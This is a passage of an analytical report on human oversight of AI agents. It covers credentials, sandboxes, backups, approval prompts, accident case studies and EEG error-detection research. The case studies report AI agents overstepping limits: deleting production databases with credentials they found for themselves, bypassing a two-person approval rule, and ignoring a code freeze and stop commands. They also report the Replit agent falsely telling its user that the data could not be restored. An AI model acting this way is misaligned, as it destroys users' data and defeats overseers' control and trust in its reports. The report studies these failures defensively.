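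People often don't use narrow credentials even when they are available. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that an agent deleted the company PocketOS's production database and backups in nine seconds. The agent had found a credential for the company's whole account with Railway, its hosting provider. Railway also offered credentials for a single project, but its setup process didn't make it obvious which one to choose, as Abdelwahab admits in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

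Software could choose the permissions instead. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that read a task and grant only the permissions it seems to need. A small specialised model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku did so in 11%, but granted more unnecessary permissions. A task missing a necessary permission would either fail or produce an approval prompt, so tight permissions can bring back the interruptions they were meant to avoid.

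Credentials also do little to limit the combined effect of many permitted actions. An agent with permission to refund up to $50 could get stuck in a loop and issue a thousand refunds. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of such limits among the main gaps in current systems.

#### Isolated environments

An agent in an isolated environment, or sandbox, works on a copy or in a restricted part of the machine. The shop could give its agent a machine with the test database and no connection to the production server, so that the agent could ruin only the test database.

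Isolation is harder to maintain when the agent's work needs real files and networks. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but demanding to maintain, because people have to configure each new capability. In the 290 reports, sandboxes sometimes blocked ordinary tests and builds, and repeated requests to run commands outside the sandbox led some users to switch it off. The agent's work also eventually has to move into production, where the sandbox no longer protects anything.

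#### Separate backups

A backup helps only if the same mistake can't destroy it too. A live second copy isn't enough, because damage to the first can spread to it almost at once. For data a business can't do without, Microsoft therefore recommends another copy that is stored separately and that nobody can alter. *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests blocking every request to delete or change a backup once it exists. Its guidance is about criminals who destroy backups to extort money, but a backup that can withstand them should also withstand an agent's mistakes.

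The "3-2-1" rule calls for three copies of the data on two kinds of storage, with one copy at another location. *321 backup*, a guide from the British government's Department for Education, lists accidental deletion among the risks the rule reduces and adds that at least one copy should be offline. Microsoft advises testing the restore procedure regularly to make sure backups work.

#### Delayed deletion

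With delayed deletion, the system hides the data at once but keeps it for a fixed period. Microsoft's *Secure your backups not just your data* recommends keeping backups for a minimum time even if someone with a valid login asks to delete them. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, keeps deleted backups for another 14 days. The NCSC's guidance also proposes delayed deletion as the default, according to a summary by the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

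Before the PocketOS deletion, Railway allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but deleted data immediately when a program made the request. Afterward, Railway extended the delay to deletions requested by programs and recovered PocketOS's data.

The delay has to be long enough for somebody to notice the deletion. Among reports of damage by agents in which it was known whether and when users noticed, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% didn't notice. A missing production database takes down the website within seconds, so 48 hours is more than enough, but a missing folder of old invoices might not be noticed until someone prepares the annual accounts. Delays also hinder deletions that have to be immediate, such as those needed to free space on a full server disk.

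#### Undo

YoloFS, a filesystem from the same study as the 290 reports, holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees which files changed and can undo the changes. In 8 of 11 tasks where a routine command did hidden damage, Claude noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, it mistook the damage for a normal part of the task, but the user could still have rejected the changes at the end.

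Wu and colleagues got a worse result when they tested YoloFS on their own 102 tasks. The agent reversed something in 66 of them, but 35% of all the tasks still ended in harm. The 35% figure seems to leave out the user's final review, which is meant to catch what the agent accepts. That review also requires the user's attention, but only once, after the work is done, and it shows real changes to files.

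Undo works only within the system that keeps the earlier versions. An executive at Rubrik, which sells a tool for reversing agents' changes, warns in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are much harder to reverse. A secret also can't be taken back after an agent has read it. For these actions, the delay has to come before the action takes effect. A shop could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, or queue refunds until the evening, so that someone can cancel them.

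### Better uses of a person's attention

It makes sense to focus human attention on payments, messages and changes to production data, because technical limits cover them least well. One way to do this is to ask users to approve plans. Users reject plans far more often than single commands, but nobody has shown that approving plans prevents destructive actions.

Another approach is to ask for approval only before actions with serious consequences. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns how often to check in. A simulated user who had approved 95% of earlier requests no longer had to approve low-risk plans, but still had to approve plans that touched security-sensitive files. No real users took part. The design takes frequent approval as a sign that the user wants fewer questions, an inference Salerno and colleagues warn against.

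YoloFS reduced prompts by asking about access to particular files and folders instead of each command. On 112 routine tasks, it averaged 0.4 prompts per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and the agent succeeded about as often. This is good evidence that a system can ask less often without hindering the agent's work. But the tests used an automated user that approved every request, so they don't show whether people would make better decisions with fewer prompts. In Yan's study of user-written rules, people who saw fewer prompts did not block more overreach.

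More evidence supports plain descriptions, since Hossain's volunteers stopped more unsafe actions when the display gave the facts behind a request. Practitioners recommend similar designs but haven't tested them. Railway shows users a list of pending changes before any take effect, and a consultant told IT Brew that he had made a scheduling agent show each proposed meeting and ask "Are you sure?"

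Another of IT Brew's interviewees, from the accounting firm PwC, would have the agent call a fixed script for critical tasks instead of choosing its own commands. The script has its own credentials and writes a file describing how to reverse what it did. If the shop's script could reset only `shop_test`, the agent could not name the wrong database. This is also only a recommendation, but the script is ordinary software that the shop can test in advance.

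#### A second approver

Banks have long required two people to release large payments, and a company could require the same before anyone deletes production data. Azure's backup service instead asks the same person for a second proof of identity before some critical operations, which makes it harder for an intruder to act but doesn't add a second person's judgment.

If two people each caught 13.6% of harmful actions, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch 1 − 0.864², or 25.4%. On the earlier assumptions, adding the second person would pay for itself if a harmful action cost more than about $5,400, slightly above the $4,800 threshold for the first. But people tend to miss the same things, and each may relax because the other is checking. If the second approver caught only what the first had already caught, the extra review would cause delay without stopping any more harmful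 actions.

Researchers don't seem to have tested a second approver for AI agents' actions, and Skitka's study of pairs is a poor guide because each pair shared one screen. A fair test would have the second person decide without seeing the first person's answer, and would give them information the first person lacked. At the shop, the second approver might be the colleague who looks after the backups, since they would know whether last night's copy had worked.

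## Accidents and near misses with a human in or out of the loop

Accident reports cover conditions that experiments mostly leave out, such as mortal danger, broken communications and operators who have watched the same system work for months. Official inquiries examined the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Uber crash of 2018. The best accounts of accidents with AI agents mostly come from the users and companies involved, who often have a reason to blame each other.

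### A missile warning in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in an early-warning centre near Moscow, and the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, saw the word "launch" on a red screen. Soviet satellites had apparently detected an American missile, and the count soon rose to five. Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". His instructions were to go by the computer and report an attack, but he telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. When nothing had exploded 23 minutes later, he knew he had been right. The satellite had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as a launch.

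No rule limited how long Petrov could think, but he knew that any delay left his leaders less time to respond. He doubted the alert because ground radar, which he trusted more than the satellites, showed no missiles, although it could detect them only well after a launch. He also thought it too good to be true that the alert had passed nearly thirty internal checks. Even so, he put his confidence at "only 50/50", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). He thought his colleagues, career soldiers trained to obey orders, would have reported an attack.

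Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his report was only one of his superiors' sources of information. An alert had already gone automatically to the general staff's headquarters, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000). According to Chatham House, a different report from Petrov could have led to a preliminary command, which would have readied the chain of command for a launch order. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on Russia's nuclear forces, said the leadership would have waited for the radars in any case, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times. Nobody can say whether Petrov prevented a war, but he did keep a human endorsement from being added to a false alarm. He was able to because he had a second source of information and a few minutes to consult it.

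### The Patriot shootdowns

Twenty years later, the crews of US Patriot air defence batteries in the Iraq war had less time and less information to check. On 23 March 2003, a battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to a summary of the British inquiry that the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot's computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew believed it was heading for them. The Tornado didn't answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed.

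The crew had about one minute to decide. Their communications equipment hadn't arrived from the United States, so they couldn't get the wider picture of the airspace from their headquarters. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general and had covered little about spotting false alarms.

A human was in the loop and made the wrong decision. A second approver at the same screen would have seen the same label and the same missing reply. Someone at headquarters with a list of returning aircraft might have stopped the launch, but only if the radio had worked and the answer had come within the minute.

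On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). The operators saw what looked like an incoming missile, and their commander ordered the launchers to be made ready. They thought they were only preparing to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. A separate order to fire would have given them a chance to notice that the track was false, though the Tornado shootdown shows how easily they might have missed it.

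The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. Patriot batteries had engaged nine Iraqi missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. The board found that the system was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. It recommended giving crews more control, although a crew that hesitated over one of the nine real missiles could have died.

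### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds in its 2019 report:

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looked down |
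| 5.6 seconds | The car's radar detected Herzberg |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognised that a collision was imminent and began a one-second delay |
| About 1 second | The operator looked up at the road |
| 0.2 seconds | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator took the steering wheel |

The software kept reclassifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to handle emergencies. But the warning left the operator a fifth of a second, less than a person needs to react.

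The NTSB concluded that an operator watching the road would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed. The operator had spent about a third of the trip looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors declined to charge Uber, which fits Elish's account of who takes the blame.

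Requiring human approval wouldn't have worked here, because a moving car can't stop and wait for it, but an automatic safeguard probably would have. Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking, which Uber's setup disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with this braking on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

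Months of smooth driving can also make a person who knows the risks less attentive. A Tesla driver who died in Florida in 2016 had used the car's Autopilot regularly and posted videos praising it. On his last trip, his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, despite repeated warnings. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes his death in its taxonomy of failures between people and AI agents.

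### Replit's false report

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent not to change anything without his permission, but it ran a database command that deleted the production records of about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin found out afterwards, so he could not stop it.

The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could recover. Operators also have to make decisions after an accident, and the agent that caused the damage is a poor source of information for those decisions.

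The freeze existed only as text that the agent read. Wang and colleagues describe a prohibition typed into a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against others. An approval prompt enforced by the surrounding program would have stopped the command until Lemkin answered. He would probably have refused, even without understanding the command, because any change proposed during a freeze is suspicious. This makes the Replit incident one of the better cases for requiring a human decision. Replit responded by promising to separate test and production databases automatically, which protects the data even when the user isn't paying attention, and to add a mode in which the agent can only plan.

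### An inbox and a stop command

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her email. OpenClaw is open-source software for running an AI agent on one's own computer. Yan notes that Yue's instructions included the words "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages without confirming first.

Yue could see from her phone what was happening and sent several messages telling the agent to stop, but it carried on. She had to get to her computer to end the process. Wang and colleagues report that the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails by then, though Gmail normally keeps deleted messages in a trash folder for 30 days, so some may have been recoverable.

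Yue said the arrangement had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost her instruction in the process. The incident shows why success on easy tasks may be poor evidence of how an agent will handle a harder one. Even though Yue had studied AI safety professionally, she took weeks of good behaviour as a sign that the instruction would hold.

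Yue noticed the problem in time to save most of her email and objected at once, but she lacked a control that worked. Her stop messages went through the same channel as her instructions, so they worked only if the agent obeyed them. An enforced prompt before the first batch of deletions would very likely have prevented the loss, since she was expecting to be asked and knew which emails she wanted to keep. A stop button on her phone that ended the process would have limited the loss.

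### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a problem with a credential and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting provider. It searched for another credential and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that he had created that credential to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete anything.

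A single request deleted the volume that held the production database, along with the volume's attached backups, in nine seconds. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and nobody at PocketOS saw a warning before the data was gone.

Crane quotes the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had broken its rules. He treats this as a confession. It may well be accurate, but a language model writing such an explanation is producing a plausible account after the event, and the Replit agent's account of its own accident was partly false.

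#### How much PocketOS recovered

The OECD's entry on the incident lists "significant data loss", and Techzine reports that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the past few months of data. Both match what Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April. By then he had restored a three-month-old backup, and Railway couldn't tell him whether anything newer had survived. Rental customers were arriving to collect cars, but his clients had no record of their bookings, and he spent the day helping to rebuild them from payment histories, calendars and emails.

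Railway restored the data on Sunday. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Crane wrote that the company did so within 30 minutes of its chief executive getting involved, and the chief executive confirmed this to ABC News. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says PocketOS has "all their data" again, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

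Railway has an obvious interest in saying so, but Crane's confirmation is more convincing because he had just attacked Railway in public and contacted lawyers. So PocketOS almost certainly got back everything, or very nearly everything, that the agent deleted. Neither company has published a detailed check, and PocketOS presumably had to merge the restored records with the bookings it had rebuilt by hand. The reports of permanent loss seem to be based on Crane's first post and were out of date within a day or two. The "30-hour outage" in many reports also comes from that post. Thirty hours had passed when he wrote it, and the missing data took longer to return.

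Crane had reason to think the backups were gone, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, but that Railway also keeps disaster-recovery copies at another site. Customers can't count on Railway to restore deleted data. In *Database Recovery*, another customer, persone950, who had no backup of their own, asked Railway to restore a production database deleted by mistake. An automated reply said that Railway doesn't recover data lost through users' own actions.

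#### Would a prompt have saved it?

Commentators, including Mondaq, quickly listed human approval among the missing safeguards. But whether approval would have helped depends on who would have asked for it and what the request would have said. The agent's command identified the volume only by a code beginning `3d2c42fb`. If Cursor had asked for approval, its prompt would probably have shown that code beside a description such as "delete the staging volume", because the agent was treating the volume as the staging one. A developer in the middle of a staging task could easily have approved the request.

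Railway was in a better position to ask, since its records could show which service was using the volume. Crane suggests that Railway should have warned that the volume held production data, and that customers should have to confirm such deletions by typing the volume's name or answering a text message or email. The warning would have given him the one fact that the agent had wrong. Asking for confirmation through another channel would also have prevented the agent from giving it itself.

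Railway didn't ask for confirmation because deployment scripts use the same interface and, as Abdelwahab explains, rely on requests running as soon as they are authenticated. A confirmation step would leave those scripts waiting for a person, so the company chose delayed deletion instead.

An approval requirement can also exist without applying to the agent. In December 2025, according to Wang and colleagues, an engineer at Amazon assigned the company's Kiro agent to fix a bug. The agent inherited the engineer's elevated access and so bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes to production. It decided to delete and recreate the environment, and a cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. Amazon disputes that AI was to blame and attributes the outage to misconfigured access. The two explanations are compatible, since the agent's access let it bypass the approval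 rule.

### How often people had a chance

Wang and colleagues searched two public databases of AI incidents, which held 3,754 records in June 2026, and kept 695 in which the failure arose between an AI system and the people who used or encountered it. They sorted these by whether a person was involved in each of the system's actions or the system took the lead. The table shows four of their twelve kinds of failure, with percentages of each column's total.

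| Failure | All 695 incidents | Person involved throughout (453) | System took the lead (242) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 (22%) | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| The failure was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it | 60 (9%) | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| An attempt to stop the system or hand over to a person failed | 42 (6%) | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
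| People could not undo the harm or put it right | 42 (6%) | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

One incident can appear in several rows, so the rows can't be added up. Many of the 695 also involve systems that wouldn't be given control of a database, because Wang and colleagues define agents broadly enough to include chatbots, voice assistants and a notification that announced the winner of a darts final before it was played. The last column is the most relevant to AI agents that run commands, though it also includes a bot that posted comments on Reddit.

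The most common of the four failures in that column is that humans had no chance to intervene. PocketOS is one of the 54 cases. In another, somebody tricked a financial company's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records with a request that looked like routine administration. The agent didn't need approval for the export, and the company's log recorded it only after the data had left.

The Patriot crews and the Uber operator faced deadlines that no approval step could have extended. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds once it began, but it could have waited for approval.

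The 17 failed attempts to regain control include the incident with Yue's inbox and one in which a telecommunications company's bot kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Crane cites a similar complaint about Cursor from December 2025. A user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the order but then ran more commands. An approval prompt might have prevented some of these accidents, but a stop control outside the model is the more direct remedy.

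The rate of unnoticed errors was lower among systems that took the lead (16% compared with 25%), but this is not good evidence that people notice agents' mistakes more readily. A database can't include errors that nobody ever notices, and people are more likely to notice a deleted production system than a wrong footnote. Most of the incidents with more autonomous systems are also recent, so the two groups come from different periods.

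Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the sample. At that rate, the 2,775 records would contain about 230 eligible incidents, so the search probably found around three-quarters of the total. None of the 23 needed a new category, which supports the list of failures, but the missed incidents could still change the percentages.

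More seriously, none of these percentages measures risk, because the databases include only incidents and don't count the sessions in which agents worked without trouble. They also don't record whether an approval step existed, so nobody can use them to compare agents that had to ask for approval with agents that didn't.

### Refusals that nobody records

A developer at the online shop who refuses `dropdb -f shop_prod` has nothing to report, because the database is still there and the refusal takes only a second. Even Petrov's decision stayed secret until his former commander revealed it after the Soviet Union collapsed. Petrov said he would otherwise have forgotten it "like a bad dream".

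Collections of accidents make human checks look worse than they are, because they leave out the commands that reviewers stopped. Suppose that 1,000 destructive commands reach human reviewers, who stop 900. At most 100 cases become public, and in every one of them a person approved the command. If the reviewers had stopped only 100, there would be up to 900 public cases, and a person would have approved the command in each of those too. Without the number of refusals, readers can't tell from the cases whether the reviewers are good or bad.

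When an agent causes an accident without asking anyone, people can easily overestimate the chance that an approval prompt would have prevented it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know an outcome judge it more predictable than people who don't, and mostly fail to notice that the knowledge has influenced them. Readers of the PocketOS story know that the volume held production data, but a person answering a prompt wouldn't have known this unless the prompt said so. Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, and at that rate a prompt would have prevented about one such accident in seven.

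Accident reports also leave out the burden the missing check would have placed on users. The PocketOS case doesn't show how many harmless deletions Railway's customers would have had to confirm, or how closely they would have read the warning after seeing it many times.

Individual cases are much better at disproving general claims than at showing how often failures happen. The Tornado shootdown shows that a human decision can fail when the person has no independent information, and the incident with Yue's inbox shows that telling an agent to ask first doesn't guarantee that it will. Aviation has a partial answer to the question of frequency in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and controllers have confidentially reported near misses since 1976. For AI agents, Wang and colleagues want incident databases to record how many steps the agent took between a person's last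 input and the damage, any approval step it faced, whether the damage was reversible, and who was harmed. Those details would make accidents easier to compare, but to cover near misses, companies would also have to report the destructive commands that somebody caught.

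## Laboratory studies that read an operator's brain and body signals

Summer Yue saw her agent deleting her email, but she had to get to her computer before she could stop it. Several laboratories have tried to shorten this kind of delay by using brain-computer interfaces to detect when a person notices a machine's mistake. Most of these interfaces use electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

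### From a brain response to a stop signal

When people notice an error, their brain activity changes in a recognisable way within about half a second. This response, called an error-related potential, occurs when they make a mistake themselves or see another person or a machine make one. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual response to a machine's error as a dip in voltage after about 250 milliseconds and a rise after about 400.

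The response is only around ten millionths of a volt, and blinks, muscle activity and unrelated thoughts all affect the same recording. Turning it into a stop signal takes several steps:

1. The operator sees the machine start a wrong action.
2. Electrodes record the operator's brain activity for a little under a second.
3. Software filters out as much of the noise as it can.
4. A classifier, trained on recordings of people watching correct and incorrect actions, gives the new recording a score.
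5. If the score is above a threshold, the machine stops, reverses its choice or asks for help.

Lowering the classifier's threshold catches more errors but produces more false alarms. The classifier has to learn from examples because the brain's error response has no fixed shape. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis, 2022) reviews seven types of error response and reports that the peaks and their timing differed even between similar tasks. The response is fairly stable over time, however. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reports that early classifiers were right about 80% of the time and worked as well several months after calibration.

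*Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Enhanced Human-Robot Interaction* (Alimardani and Hiraki, 2020) describes three kinds of interface. In an active interface, the user performs a mental task, such as imagining a hand movement to steer a cursor. A reactive interface measures the response to a stimulus, as when a user picks a letter by attending to it while letters flash on a screen. A passive interface reads brain activity that the user isn't trying to produce, including error responses and signs of drowsiness. The machine has to infer from a passive signal whether the person wants it to stop, whereas a deliberate command shows this directly.

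### Robots that respond to error signals

Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, in *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (2017), had people watch the robot Baxter reach for one of two objects. A light showed the person which object was correct. Baxter then moved its arm sideways to indicate its choice, which was right 70% of the time. A classifier used 800 milliseconds of the person's EEG and took another 10 to 30 milliseconds to classify it. If it detected an error response, Baxter switched to the other object.

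Only five of the twelve participants controlled the robot with their brain signals, and the researchers excluded one of those five because he had been meditating. When they analysed the recordings afterwards, the classifier was right 64% of the time, compared with 56% when they shuffled the labels. It did worse in real time, when it had less data to learn from.

With only two objects, Baxter's final choice is correct exactly when the classifier is. Baxter chose correctly 70% of the time on its own and the classifier is right 64% of the time, so following its output would make Baxter less accurate than ignoring the person. The researchers had set the threshold to favour catching errors, because a missed error could injure someone. That makes sense for a robot that stops when it gets an alarm, but Baxter switched objects, so every false alarm turned a correct choice into a mistake.

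People also reacted when Baxter misread them, and this secondary response was about twice as large. When Baxter had wrongly abandoned a correct choice, a classifier recognised the reaction with 87% accuracy, compared with 58% by chance. The researchers did this analysis only after the sessions and suggested that a later robot could use the secondary response to correct itself again.

The same laboratories then built a robot that stopped so that a person could correct it. In *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals* (2018), DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues had seven untrained people supervise a robot as it moved a drill to one of three targets on a mock aircraft fuselage. If the classifier detected an error response, the robot halted, and the person chose the correct target by flicking a hand left or right. Electrodes on the forearm detected these gestures. The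 robot's first choice was correct in 69.5% of trials and its final choice in 97.3%.

This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show how much the brain signals contributed, because people could also interrupt the robot with a gesture when the classifier had detected nothing. The experiment had no gesture-only condition for comparison. A correction added an average of 8.2 seconds when it began with a detected error response and 5.6 seconds when it began with a gesture. Both figures include a 3.5-second wait to see whether the person would gesture again.

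In about five hours, the system registered only 17 gestures that nobody had made, but it missed 15% of deliberate gestures to the right and 32% of those to the left. The researchers removed trials in which people said they had been distracted. That is reasonable when testing equipment, but distraction is one of the main reasons operators miss an agent's mistakes.

In both experiments, a switch under the robot's arm signalled exactly when the classifier should look for a response. Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019) worked without such a signal in *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials during the continuous control of a robot*. Fifteen people steered a robotic arm towards a target by moving their own hand. In 30% of trials, the arm stopped responding at an unpredictable moment and rose five centimetres. The classifier checked the EEG every 18 milliseconds, and people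 regained control if it detected their response.

The system detected 70.0% of the errors, mostly within a second, and raised no false alarm in 86.8% of the correct trials. Correct trials lasted only about two seconds, so there were roughly four false alarms per minute of normal movement. The researchers let the arm keep moving through these to avoid disrupting the experiment, so participants never experienced them. An operator whose robot stopped four times a minute would probably switch the system off.

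None of these systems is clearly faster than a button. Someone with a finger on a button can usually press it within a second of noticing a problem, and the classifiers need about as long. Brain signals are more useful to people whose hands are busy or who can't move them.

Even a one-second delay may be too long to stop a software agent. Baxter's sideways movement gave the classifier time to work before the robot touched anything, but no visible movement comes before a deletion. The agent would have to display the command and wait before running it, as at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where a person has a limited time to veto.

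### When errors are rare

In these experiments, machines make mistakes far more often than most operators would tolerate. In the studies of cursors, robots and simulated cars that Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues list, between 15% and 80% of events were errors. A classifier that works well at those error rates can be nearly useless when errors are rare.

Suppose a classifier detects 80% of errors and raises a false alarm on 20% of harmless actions, and one action in 100 is an error. Out of 1,000 actions, 10 are errors, and the classifier detects 8 of them. It also raises false alarms on 198 of the 990 harmless actions. Only 8 of the 206 alarms, or about 4%, are real.

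The table shows the share of alarms that would be real in this example, at the rates Lopes-Dias and colleagues measured, and at the rates of the early version of Claude Code's automated reviewer.

| Detector | 30% of actions are errors | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example (80% detected, 20% false alarms) | 63% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Lopes-Dias and colleagues (70.0% detected, 13.2% false alarms) | 69% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
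| Automated reviewer (83% detected, 0.4% false alarms) | 99% | 68% | 17% |

The comparison is rough because the rates come from very different tasks, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Most of the gap comes from the false alarm rate. If one action in 100 is an error, a brain-signal classifier with a 20% false alarm rate would be right in fewer than 5% of its alarms, even if it detected every error. For half the alarms to be real at the original 80% detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 0.8%.

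The signal can still be useful when most alarms are false. If each alarm only prompted the operator to look again, the operator would review 206 actions instead of 1,000, and 4% of them would be errors instead of 1%. But people who find that 25 of every 26 alarms are false tend to stop taking them seriously. False alarms also led Uber to delay its test cars' braking by a second.

Reading the secondary response could help. Suppose the machine announces that it is stopping, and a second classifier recognises 80% of mistaken stops but wrongly cancels 20% of correct ones. If the two classifiers' mistakes are unrelated, about 40 false alarms and 6 correct ones remain, so 14% of alarms are correct, up from 4%. However, the system would then miss 4 of the 10 errors.

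Chavarriaga and colleagues report that the brain's response to errors is larger when errors are less common, so a rare mistake might be easier to detect from brain signals than one in a laboratory. That applies only if the operator notices the mistake, and people often miss rare events.

### Learning from many responses

Brain signals may be better suited to training a machine than to stopping it. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and learns to choose those that earn more. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe using the brain's error response as a negative reward. People produce this response without extra effort, and it can reflect preferences that are hard to write as a formula.

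Training can tolerate much more noise because the agent can repeat an action. At the earlier rates of 80% and 20%, trying a bad action 25 times would set off about 20 alarms, while trying a good one 25 times would set off about 5. That difference is clear even though any single alarm is unreliable. But an agent can safely repeat a deletion 25 times only in a test environment, and repetition doesn't help if the person consistently mistakes the bad action for a good one.

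A machine that learns from errors also has to identify whose error it was. In *Brain computer interface to distinguish between self and other related errors* (Dimova-Edeleva, Ehrlich and Cheng, 2022), people and a programmed agent took turns moving an object along a marked path. Sometimes the agent made a wrong move, and sometimes the object moved in a direction the person hadn't chosen. Across ten people, a classifier told these two kinds of error apart with 72.6% accuracy. The machine could then change its decisions after the agent's errors and leave them unchanged when it had only misread the person's command.

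None of the experiments described here tested an action with serious consequences. The worst a machine could do was choose the wrong target, stop responding or leave a marked path. None involved an AI agent that could delete files, spend money or send messages, so they don't show whether people respond the same way to a destructive command on a screen.

### Operators with other things to do

Approval prompts often fail because the operator is busy, and reading brain signals doesn't avoid this problem. In *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control*, Yasuhara and Nambu (2025) had people try to move a cursor by imagining hand movements while they balanced a ball on a board. The cursor went the wrong way in 30% of trials, whatever the person imagined. They analysed data from 25 people and compared three conditions: no ball, a light ball and a heavy one.

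They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of errors detected and the share of correct movements recognised as correct. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Condition | Classifier trained on the same condition | Classifier trained without a ball |
|---|---|---|
| No ball | 67.6% | – |
| Light ball | 67.0% | 64.9% |
| Heavy ball | 61.3% | 60.7% |

The average brain response didn't change measurably between conditions. Accuracy dropped reliably only when the researchers applied the classifier trained on data recorded without a ball to people balancing the heavy ball. A company would have the same problem if it calibrated a headset in a quiet room and then used it during ordinary work.

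Even the best of these results would be weak in practice. If a classifier with 67.6% balanced accuracy recognises errors and correct actions equally well, and one action in 100 is an error, only about 2% of the actions it flags will be errors. With the heavy ball, where balanced accuracy was 61.3%, the figure is 1.6%. Yasuhara and Nambu tested the classifiers only on recordings, and left out trials in which the ball had rolled out of its area, when the other task demanded the most attention.

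Attention and involvement also affect the strength of the signal. Somon and colleagues cite a study in which people whose minds were wandering had a smaller response to feedback about their performance. Chavarriaga and colleagues report smaller error responses when people only watch a device than when they control it. Dimova-Edeleva and colleagues found smaller responses to the agent's errors than to errors in carrying out the person's own commands. So the signal is likely to be weakest in an operator whose mind has started to wander after an hour of watching a reliable agent.

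### Adjusting automation to the operator

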